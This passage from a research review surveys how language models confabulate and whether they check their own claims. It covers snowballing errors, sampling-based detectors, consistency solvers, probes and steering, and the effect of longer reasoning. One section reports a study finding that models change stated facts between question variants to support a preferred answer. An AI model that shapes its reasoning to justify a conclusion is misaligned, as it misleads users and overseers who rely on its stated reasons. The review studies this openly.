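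More recent work supports the point about order. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that a prompt for structured reasoning lost its benefit when other instructions made the model state its conclusion first. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of a reply out of order and so may settle on a final answer before the reasoning that appears above it. When replies had a marked slot for the answer, delaying that slot improved accuracy on all three models tested, compared with an equivalent delay to part of the reasoning. This supports the
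 view that it matters when the model commits to an answer, even if the answer appears last on the page.

### Whether newer models still snowball

Later researchers have mostly inserted errors into the model's context instead of waiting for the model to make them, which gives better control but tests something slightly different. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) varied the share of wrong results in the history of a long task and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models made more new errors as that share rose, and the effect was stronger in larger models. The exception was the Qwen3 family with reasoning mode switched on, whose accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier result was wrong.

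*PHRBench* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It gave 18 models science and coding questions, each with either true or false background information. Accuracy was on average 7.7 percentage points lower with false background than with true, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 44.7%. Few responses explicitly corrected the false premise and then reached the right answer. Some of the drop may come from losing helpful information, since the comparison was with true background rather than no background. GPT-5.2's replies averaged only about 45 tokens, so they contained little visible reasoning that could have corrected the premise.

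At least some reasoning models also fail to resist claims in context that they can reject in isolation. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The larger of these were nearly perfect at identifying irrelevant thoughts as unhelpful. When the researchers inserted the same thoughts into the models' own reasoning traces, the models often failed to recover. *MM-Snowball* (2026) reports that models given images tend to stay consistent with a corrupted conversation even when the image contradicts it.

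Accuracy without such errors predicts accuracy with them better for some models than for others. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on each problem with and without two earlier mistakes in the conversation. The correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, so after the mistakes, GPT-4.1 did little better on problems it usually got right than on other problems.

Models also contradict themselves without any planted error. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 frontier models on variants of the same question and found cases where a model's stated facts changed between variants in whichever way supported its answer. Differences in recall could explain some of this, but the researchers think the pattern is too systematic for that to be the whole explanation. They suspect that the model is already biased towards one answer and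 alters the facts to fit it.

The most detailed evidence on unprompted snowballing comes from Chakrabarti (2026), who checked the individual claims in long answers by open models in *Reliability Scales Inversely*. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. At 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. Over the same range, the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%. Larger models made far fewer unsupported claims in total, but the ones they made were more clustered. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable fits these results poorly.

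Runs of errors could reflect obscure subtopics, where a model would get several facts wrong anyway. To test whether earlier text causes later errors, Chakrabarti had a second model, usually a stronger one, score the candidate tokens. Where the two models diverged sharply, the procedure reduced the spread of their disagreement but kept its average the same. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. What a model has just written therefore probably contributes to later errors. The result doesn't show that the model could have prevented them alone, since the correction used another model's probabilities at every step.

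### Disagreement across repeated answers

A follow-up question exposes snowballed claims, but someone has to know which question to ask. A more general method is to ask the original question again and see whether the answer changes.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applied this to whole passages. GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and then wrote 20 more versions of each with more randomness. The versions should broadly agree if the model has learned about the person and diverge if it is making things up. In the simplest variant, a language model judges whether each of the 20 versions supports a given sentence from the first article. The sentence's score is the fraction of versions that don't support it, so a birthplace that 15 of the 20 fail to support scores 0.75.

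Human annotators had labelled all 1,908 sentences and found at least some false information in 73% of them. A random detector would therefore score 73 out of 100 on the measure Manakul and colleagues used, which rewards ranking false sentences above true ones. Using GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 83. SelfCheckGPT did considerably better than methods based on those probabilities and needed only the generated text, so it also works on models whose probabilities are hidden.

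Comparing texts raises the problem that the same fact can be worded in many ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* deals with this by measuring disagreement between meanings. The procedure is:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. The main experiments used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model or a smaller classifier trained to judge implication makes this decision.
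3. Calculate how evenly the answers are spread over the groups.

In the simpler, discrete version, which *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, the share of answers in group *k* is *p*ₖ and the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ.

Suppose five samples about the chemist's birth year are "1953", "She was born in 1953", "The year was 1953", "1948" and "1951". There are three groups, with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Using natural logarithms,

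H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95.

If all five answers had given 1953, the entropy would be 0, however they were worded. Five different years would give ln 5, or about 1.61, the highest possible value with five samples. An entropy calculated over exact wordings would be 1.61 even if all five answers gave 1953 in different words. The full version of the method weights the groups by the model's own probabilities instead of counting answers, and performs about equally well.

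Researchers usually measure such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The models were from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, and semantic entropy's AUROC hardly varied with their size.

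Two generated biographies of the same person may cover different topics, such as family and career, so the researchers split each biography into single claims. They had a model write questions that each claim would answer, then sampled new answers to those questions. On 150 claims that GPT-4 made about 21 people with few online biographies, this method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

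Grouping answers by meaning can also cause mistakes. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method groups two answers only if each implies the other. Here the full date implies the year, but the year doesn't imply the full date, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes a score calculated from the token probabilities of one answer, with no repeated sampling or comparison. Across eight question sets and ten models, its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that sample many answers. Much of the uncertainty that repeated sampling reveals may therefore already be present in the probabilities of the first answer. If so, the model had a usable warning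 but lacked a habit of abstaining in response, and the success of detectors that compare sampled answers does not prove that models need to compare their claims.

### Errors that never vary

Semantic entropy is designed to detect only confabulations in the narrower sense, those that vary from sample to sample. Sebastian Farquhar, one of its inventors, acknowledged in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement that it won't catch consistent mistakes.

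In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat their errors. For each question that a model got wrong, they drew 15 more answers, and if all 15 meant the same as the original, they called the error self-consistent. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. As model size increased, the number of inconsistent errors fell steeply, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors were self-consistent.

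The share of wrong answers that a model repeats depends on how randomly and how many times it is sampled. Tan and colleagues sampled with fairly low randomness, which makes agreement more likely. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, models repeated between a third and two-thirds of their wrong answers on a second attempt, depending on the model, and some of those answers would probably have changed on a third or fourth.

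Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors across four models and two question sets, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors. The low scores on self-consistent errors are almost inevitable, because Tan and colleagues selected those errors for their lack of variation. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because a model's answers sometimes vary when it is right.

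Other kinds of detector also did worse on self-consistent errors. One of them shows the model its answer and measures the probability it assigns to "true", which is about as close as a single prompt can get to checking the answer against stored knowledge. Its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent errors and 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones, so it still provided some information about errors that repetition could not expose. Tan and colleagues don't know where self-consistent errors come from, but suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

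Different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Llama is five times larger, so it may have answered many of those questions correctly. Still, adding signals from a second model improved detection for every model tested, even when the second model was much smaller. A second model is a weak outside check because both models may have been trained on much of the same text.

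Chakrabarti found a related weakness in long answers. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run, and these later claims were nearly four times as common. A plausible reason is that the first error narrows what can follow. A model unsure where the chemist studied might name a different university each time, but once "Leipzig" is in the text, it may name the same Leipzig professor in every sample, giving the later claim low entropy even though it depends on a guess.

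Plausible numbers cause the same difficulty when one model checks another's work. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), five models acting as sceptics looked for 346 false values near the start of a chain of models. The weakest, Llama-3-70B, caught 51%, and the best, Qwen3.5-397B, caught 87%, missing about 45. A checker can see that a revenue figure is wrong if it is off by a factor of a thousand, but needs the true figure to catch a false one of roughly the right size. The paper calls this a structural ceiling, although the wide gap between the models suggests that the best one may not have reached it.

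### Making answers obey logical rules

Detectors only flag suspicious claims, but other methods correct them by collecting many of a model's answers and changing some until the whole set is consistent. These methods test the missing-check hypothesis quite directly, because researchers add the relation check and then measure whether the answers become more accurate.

*BeliefBank* does this with a weighted MaxSAT solver, a program that marks claims as true or false so that the total penalty is as low as possible. The penalty, or weight, for overruling the model is larger if the model was more confident, and the weight for breaking a rule is set in advance. In an invented example, a model outputs the claims that a swallow is a bird, with a weight of 0.9, and that a swallow is a fish, with a weight of 0.6. The rule that no bird is a fish has a weight of 2.

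| Solver's choice | Cost of overruling the model | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both claims | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Reject "fish" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Reject "bird" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reject both | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The solver picks the cheapest option and rejects "fish", so the answers become both consistent and true.

Now suppose the model also claims, with a weight of 0.5, that a swallow has gills, and there is a second rule, also with a weight of 2, that no bird has gills. Rejecting both false claims carries a penalty of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, while rejecting "bird" carries a penalty of only 0.9 and satisfies both rules. The solver therefore rejects the one true claim and returns a consistent description of a fish. The outcome depends on whether the model's total confidence across related claims favours the truth, so the method is vulnerable to errors that support each other,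 such as those produced by snowballing.

In practice, resolving contradictions has often improved accuracy. On simple facts about animals and plants, using *BeliefBank*'s solver and adding relevant beliefs to later prompts improved both consistency and accuracy. ConCoRD, a 2022 system by Eric Mitchell and colleagues, needs no hand-written rules. It generates several candidate answers to each question, uses a separate model to judge which answers contradict or imply each other, and passes these judgements to a similar solver. It made several question-answering systems more accurate, including one that answers questions about images, whose accuracy rose by 5 percentage points.

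Maieutic prompting, published the same year by Jaehun Jung and colleagues, has the model explain why a statement would be true and why it would be false, then do the same for the explanations. A solver looks for the most consistent way to label the statements in the resulting tree true or false. On true-or-false questions that require common sense, maieutic prompting was up to 20% more accurate than other prompting methods.

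A later system separates consistency from truth more clearly. In *Language Models with Rationality* (2023), Nora Kassner and colleagues built a graph of the beliefs behind each answer and used a solver to minimise the contradictions in it. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, but overall accuracy stayed about the same. This is what one would expect if the remaining errors are mostly among the many sets of claims that are consistent but false.

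These systems also draw on human knowledge. People chose the rules about birds and fish, and the model that judges contradictions for ConCoRD learned from human-labelled examples. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from this knowledge rather than from comparing the model's claims. The experiments used models from 2023 or earlier and mostly short factual or commonsense questions, where related claims are plentiful. By contrast, few useful rules link a fact such as a stranger's birthday to other claims.

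### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

Reasoning models make many more claims per question, which gives a relation check more to compare. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, show why the final answers alone can mislead. They asked a small DeepSeek reasoning model which city a company founded by Robert Smith had its headquarters in. Three of four answers agreed on New York, which was wrong. The reasoning traces disagreed about the company. One had settled on a firm called "Smith & Nance", another on the advertising agency Ogilvy and a third on the broker Smith Barney.

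Their detector, RACE, first has a trained model condense each trace to the steps that lead to its answer. It then adds up four scores:

- how strongly the steps of the main trace contradict the traces from five other samples, with more weight on steps that matter to the answer;
- how much the sampled answers disagree, using a refinement of semantic entropy called SINdex;
- how poorly the main trace predicts the sampled answers;
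- what share of the names in the full trace are missing from the condensed one, as a sign of speculation.

If a full trace mentions ten people and companies and the condensed version keeps four, the last score is 0.6. A higher total means the answer is more likely to be false. The table shows the AUROC, as a percentage, of RACE and the best answer-only method in each test.

| Question set | DeepSeek-R1, best answer-only | DeepSeek-R1, RACE | QwQ-32B, best answer-only | QwQ-32B, RACE |
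|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 75.4 | 76.7 | 78.2 | 81.0 |
| TriviaQA | 81.6 | 83.1 | 88.8 | 91.0 |
| NQ-Open | 66.7 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 76.3 |
| SQuAD | 88.3 | 89.0 | 80.3 | 77.4 |

RACE wins seven of these eight comparisons, usually by one to four points. The gain over the strongest rival is modest, but that rival varies from test to test, so a user would not know in advance which answer-only method to pick. Ordinary semantic entropy did badly on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Its AUROC was between 52 and 56 for all six reasoning models on which Wang and colleagues could run it, well below its average of 79 in the original tests, which used older models and different questions.

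Most of the benefit seems to come from the score for contradictions between traces. When Wang and colleagues removed one score at a time on HotpotQA, removing this score hurt performance most for all five models they tested. Used alone, it matched or beat the answer-disagreement score on every model, while the speculation score alone was barely better than chance.

The condensing step is essential. Comparing the raw traces in the same way often gave results close to chance, presumably because a model that tries and abandons several ideas will contradict itself even when it reaches a right answer. Traces are also hard to judge from their surface because, as *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) points out, late steps in a false trace tend to draw on earlier false ones and so can appear well supported. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning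 Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found cases where a model's reflection on a false claim reinforced it.

In a test with a small model, RACE added about 49% to the time needed for a single answer, compared with 41% for SINdex alone, so reading the reasoning adds little time once the extra samples exist. RACE has the same limitation that Tan and colleagues found for answers, which is that it finds no contradiction when every sample repeats the same error, such as when every reasoning trace names the same wrong company and therefore reaches the same wrong city.

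## What a network's internal activity shows about checking

The missing-check hypothesis has two versions. In the absent-check version, the network never computes whether its claims fit together. In the unused-check version, it does compute this, but the result has too little effect on the output. A model's text alone rarely shows which version is right. For example, GPT-4 contradicted its original answer when asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, but the new question may have triggered a calculation that it did not do when writing that answer. Researchers have therefore looked for the check in the network's internal activity.

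### Reading and changing the activity

A network passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, and the final layer's list determines the probabilities for the next token. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers.

A probe is a simple classifier that takes the hidden state *h* from one layer and calculates

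*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*).

The probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight from *w*, then adds up the products and a constant *b*. The function σ turns the total into a probability. Researchers choose the weights that best separate a set of labelled examples, such as coherent and incoherent sentences, then test the probe on new ones. They have used probes to find many kinds of information in hidden states, including the positions of pieces on a game board.

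A probe can succeed just by picking up the wording of a question, so careful researchers compare it with a classifier given only the words. It may also find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers apply steering, which changes the hidden state *h* to *h* + α*d*, where *d* is a direction (a list of numbers as long as *h*) and α sets the strength of the push. If a push along *d* makes the model decline questions it used to answer, and pushes of the same size in random directions don't, then *d* can affect whether the model answers.

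### Stories that contradict themselves

In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2026), de Langis, Öncel and colleagues used 25 pairs of short stories. Psychologists wrote 18 of the pairs for research on human reading, and the team wrote the rest with help from Claude. The two stories in a pair differ in only one passage. In one pair, Mary either never worries about her diet or has been a strict vegetarian for ten years. Both versions later include the same target sentence, in which she orders a cheeseburger and fries.

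All six models gave the target sentences a lower average probability in the incoherent stories. The researchers then trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the target sentence and at the end of the story. They also asked each model to rate the story's coherence on a seven-point scale, with 30 prompt variants. The last two models in the table are reasoning models.

| Model | Probe accuracy, target sentence | Probe accuracy, end of story | Mean rating, coherent | Mean rating, incoherent |
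|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85% | 60% | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 63% | 6.17 | 5.00 |

Qwen2.5 7B shows the mismatch most clearly. A probe could tell the two versions apart from its hidden states with 80% accuracy, yet the model's ratings for them were almost identical. Asking the models a true-or-false question about whether a story was coherent did not help. The signal may fade as the story goes on, or it may stay at the target sentence, where it is still accessible through attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens.

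This looks like an unused check, but the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples and applied to the right sentence. A vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger is also odd rather than impossible, so a small deduction might be fair. The study's human data are reading times, which don't show how far a person's rating would drop.

De Langis and colleagues conclude that reasoning did not remove the problem. R1-Distill-Llama separated the two versions no better than the ordinary Llama model of the same size. Qwen3 did much better than Qwen2.5 7B, but it is also a newer model, so the improvement may not come from its reasoning. Qwen3's reasoning traces included false alarms, such as a remark that it was "a bit odd" for a character to do extra workouts before and after his walks.

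Both reasoning models are small, and stronger ones can be far better at flagging contradictions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory descriptions of where objects lay on a map. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini flagged the contradiction 99% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 58%, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, which writes no reasoning trace. Small models trained on R1's output flagged it 31% to 41% of the time. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), which tested open models on inconsistent premises, reasoning models also did better than the others, but none reached the benchmark's 95% threshold.

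### Deserts, dogs and surprise

Ten of the incoherent stories contain an event that clashes with its setting, such as a rainstorm in a desert. In the other fifteen, a character acts against an established trait, as when Kim, who pets every dog she sees, runs from one in fear. Probes generally detected the setting conflicts more easily, and those conflicts also lowered the probability of the target sentence more.

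De Langis and colleagues suggest that this is because general knowledge about deserts is enough to make the rainstorm unlikely, whereas Kim's love of dogs is known only from the story. If so, the models rely more on what usually happens than on keeping track of the story. Human readers spent about the same time on the target sentences of both kinds (1.97 and 1.91 seconds), but this is weak evidence that people treat the two kinds alike, because the comparison doesn't isolate the extra time caused by a contradiction.

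The probes might have been detecting surprise instead of contradiction, so the researchers also tested versions of the incoherent stories with an added explanation. In Mary's case, her friend Joan had overheard people discussing a vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary, which makes the cheeseburger consistent with the story. Probes separated these explained stories from the incoherent ones with 41% to 64% accuracy, compared with 80% to 92% for the original pairs in the same analysis.

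That result favours surprise as the explanation, but the probes were also close to chance at separating the explained stories from the ordinary coherent ones. If hidden states tracked surprise alone, they should differ between an unexpected cheeseburger and an expected one. The experiment used too few stories to determine what the signal represents.

### A verdict that doesn't reach the answer

Logic problems allow tighter control than stories. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model answered "YES" every time.

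A probe on the network's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, on types of argument it hadn't seen in training. Some of that came from how plausible the conclusion sounded on its own, since a probe still reached 0.82 when the researchers removed the premises. But for invalid conclusions that used the same words and swapped who did what, the AUROC was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them. So the network had performed a relation check, comparing the conclusion with the premises.

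The result of that check even reached the output. Let *m* be the score the model gives the token "YES" minus the score it gives "NO", so that it answers "YES" when *m* is above zero. In the experiment, *m* was positive on every trial, so the model always answered "YES". But *m* tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.89. Raising the threshold from zero to about 2.9 increased accuracy from 50% to 81%, with no change to the network.

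This is the clearest case of an unused check, but it comes from a very small model. The version with 4 billion parameters answered 93% of the questions correctly, and a probe on its hidden states got 95%, so the probe found little information that the model wasn't already using.

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The model called 58 of 85 statements paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones, while a probe separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 (0.5 is chance). But all the coherent statements were specially written controls, so the probe may have partly learned to recognise controls.

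Researchers have found parts of a network that carry out something like a relation check in arithmetic. *The Validation Gap* (2025) identifies "consistency heads" in four small models. These attention components respond to whether the digits of a calculated result match those of the final answer. This comparison misses an error when the same wrong number appears in both places, because the digits still match. Altering the activity of a few of these heads made the models better at detecting such repeated errors.

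### Recognising a name

The best-understood internal signal connected with confabulation concerns whether the model recognizes a name, not whether it detects a contradiction. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if Google's Gemma 2 got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once.

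One feature was active on known names of all four kinds, such as Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and another on unknown names, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". When the researchers steered the smaller Gemma 2 chat model with the unknown-name feature, the model declined nearly every question. Steering with the known-name feature could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it otherwise declined to discuss. The unknown-name feature also reduced how much attention the fact-retrieving parts of the network paid to the name, so it affected recall as well as the decision to answer.

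Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how such signals control whether Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer a question. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer. The name of an unknown person, Michael Batkin, doesn't activate the "known entity" features, so Claude says it lacks the information. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude said fairly consistently that Batkin played chess.

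The same thing can happen without any intervention. If Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, the known-entity features may still suppress the default refusal, and Anthropic says the model will then "confabulate". For example, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The features come from a replacement model that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained to approximate parts of the original network, so this account may miss some of what happens in Claude itself.

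The features respond to a name before the model has made any claim about the person, and they don't compare one claim with another, so none of this is a relation check. In the biography of the woman born in 1953 who graduated at 22 in 1972, the dates conflict. If she is famous, her name will suppress the refusal, and the mechanism won't detect the conflict. If she is obscure, the mechanism may prevent the whole biography, including any true statements. It can therefore stop a model from inventing a stranger's birthday, which a relation check can't do, but it does little to prevent false details about well-known people.

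### From familiarity to "I don't know"

A model can have a good familiarity signal and still answer every question. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested 12 models on 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones. In every model family, probes could separate the real names from the invented ones before the model began its answer. Only one model, Gemma-4-12B, declined to answer any questions. Qwen3-14B answered confidently throughout and was right only 16% of the time even on the most popular tenth of the names.

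In Gemma-4-12B, steering along the familiarity direction towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals from 24% to 100% for well-known names, and steering the other way lowered them from 73% to zero for unknown names. Qwen3-14B seems not to have learned to act on the familiarity signal, as one would expect if training rewarded guessing.

The signal that drives a refusal may also be crude. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model declined to answer 147, all of them about events after its training data ended. It never declined the obscure older questions, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Nearly every question about recent events named a year, so a date was probably a stronger trigger for refusal than missing knowledge.

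Steering changed this model's opening words more easily than the rest of its answer. The right steering made it begin every answer with a phrase typical of refusals, but only about a third of the answers were real refusals. In the others, the model went back to answering the question. Forcing it to start with those words, without steering, produced real refusals at the same rate.

Researchers also disagree about whether the direction that distinguishes invented names from real ones can be used to make a model decline to answer. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found that hidden states in Gemma 2 2B separated real from invented names perfectly from the fifth layer onwards. Pushing the hidden states along the direction that best captured this difference made the model invent more. Amplifying a feature specific to unrecognised names had no effect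 on refusals.

Ferrando and colleagues made the same model refuse nearly 100% of the time, but they used a different feature and a push about twice the size of the hidden state. Galeone and colleagues found that many different directions can detect an invented name, though few of them may affect the answer. The network may therefore still use the information even if a single push fails. A successful push, in turn, may not resemble anything the network does without intervention.

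Whether a model makes up an answer also depends on which relation the question asks about. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked models about invented people and things, so the right response was always to decline. Models made up answers more often when the network represented the relation by a simple rule that works in much the same way for every subject. Such a rule can produce a plausible answer even for a name the model has never seen.

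### Probes for true answers

A network can recognise a person and still be wrong about them, so researchers use other probes to predict whether an answer is true. If a network contained a reliable signal of whether its answers were true, many confabulations would be avoidable without new information.

A model's internal activity carries some information about whether its answer is wrong. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a small Gemma chat model that was active before the answer and predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), reports that certain layers in reasoning models hold information about whether an answer is correct, and that this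 information is closely related to when the model reflects on its work. The survey also cites evidence that such reflection mostly confirms the first answer.

A probe can predict correctness accurately just by detecting which questions are hard, so Kazei compared each probe with classifiers given only features of the question, such as its wording and topic. On the 784 questions, the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. On two other question sets, the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B improved predictions by 21 to 25 points. A Llama probe trained on one set and applied to another kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while probes for Qwen and Gemma lost most of theirs.

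Llama's developers had trained it to decline questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, and the published reports on Qwen and Gemma describe no such step. This could explain the difference, although three model families are too few to be sure. If it does, later training may help to create a usable truth signal, rather than every network already having one that it does not use.

Villuri and colleagues give another reason for caution. When they had models write out their own conclusions, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes of the hidden state did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.95 for the visible features and 0.82 for the hidden state. These models often failed by writing fragments, which could be seen without access to the network.

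Probes also do worse on logical errors. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) used a probe to find claims that a source text did not support. The probe scored 0.97 to 0.99 on news articles, where 1 is perfect, but 0.75 on stories whose contradictions were mostly logical. That was still better than the other methods tested.

### Which errors fit which version

The idea that models check for consistency but don't use the result is best supported for conflicts within a short text. Small networks can compare a conclusion with its premises, or a sentence with the story before it, and still give an answer that doesn't reflect the comparison. The evidence is weaker for claims a model makes itself, because most of these experiments used text that someone else had written.

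The absent-check version fits better when a comparison takes several steps. Villuri and colleagues also described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the 0.6-billion-parameter model whether the ant ended up at a given position. The model again said "YES" every time. After two or three moves, a probe could partly separate right positions from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.70. After four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.58, close to chance. The model first needed to work out where the ant was, since the probe found almost no signal that it could have used by adjusting its threshold or learning to act on internal signals.

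Writing out the steps could supply such a calculation. On the logic problems, the same small model reached 90% accuracy when it could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 81% when only the threshold was moved. Villuri and colleagues think the reasoning added computation rather than just correcting a bias towards "YES", but they did not test how it did so.

When a language model is asked about a person it doesn't know, the network often has a signal that the name is unfamiliar. In some models this signal leads to abstention, while in others it has little effect. Inventing facts about such a person is a failure to act on missing knowledge, which neither version of the missing-check explanation describes well. When a model gives the wrong birth year for a famous person, the familiarity signal favours answering. Whether the network has a better signal that the answer may be wrong seems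 to depend on the model and how its developers trained it.

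## Experiments that vary how long a model reasons

The small Qwen3 model did better on logic problems after writing out its reasoning, but its prompt contained every premise. A question about who won an engineering award in 2010 doesn't include the facts needed to answer it, so a model without a search tool can reason only from what it learned in training. If models confabulate about such facts because they skip a consistency check, longer reasoning should lower the rate of wrong answers. Some experiments show that reasoning recovers facts that a direct answer misses, while others show that it adds false claims.

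### Longer reasoning in fourteen models

Zhao and colleagues proved a limit on what extra computation can extract from fixed weights, and also measured what that computation does in practice. They tested 14 reasoning models, without search access, on 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, and all 824 from FRAMES. FACTS Parametric reflects what ordinary users ask, while FRAMES questions combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

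The researchers lengthened the reasoning in whatever way each model allowed. OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini have an effort setting, while Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a token budget. For the Qwen3 models and those distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop, which made it continue. They also told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise say "I don't know". They left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined more than 80% of the questions when given it.

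More reasoning rarely improved accuracy. o4-mini produced over eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three sets. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, gained 3 to 5 percentage points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but did not improve further at high effort. The main exception was Gemini 2.5, whose accuracy on SimpleQA rose by more than 6 points as its reasoning budget increased from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smallest budgets ran out before the model had finished reasoning.

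Wrong answers often became more common with longer reasoning. On SimpleQA, the wrong-answer rate rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, by more than 15 for GPT-5 mini, by 12 for o3-mini and by 9 for GPT-5. It fell by about 4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. Most of the other models showed no consistent trend.

To find out where these changes came from, Zhao and colleagues looked at questions that a model got wrong at one reasoning length but not at another. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. For Grok-3 mini, 93% of the errors it avoided at high effort became abstentions, and the other 7% became correct answers. So longer reasoning mostly changed whether a model answered, in opposite directions for the two models. This is consistent with the extra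 text exposing doubtful claims in Grok-3 mini but making them seem better supported in gpt-oss-20b.

On 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, extra reasoning roughly halved GPT-5 mini's wrong answers when it could search, but increased them when it couldn't. One question asks for the title of a 1980s animated film, given that someone who wrote about it in 2023 shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal. A search can return a document that contradicts the model's guess, and further reasoning alone can't provide that outside check.

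### Text that supports a guess

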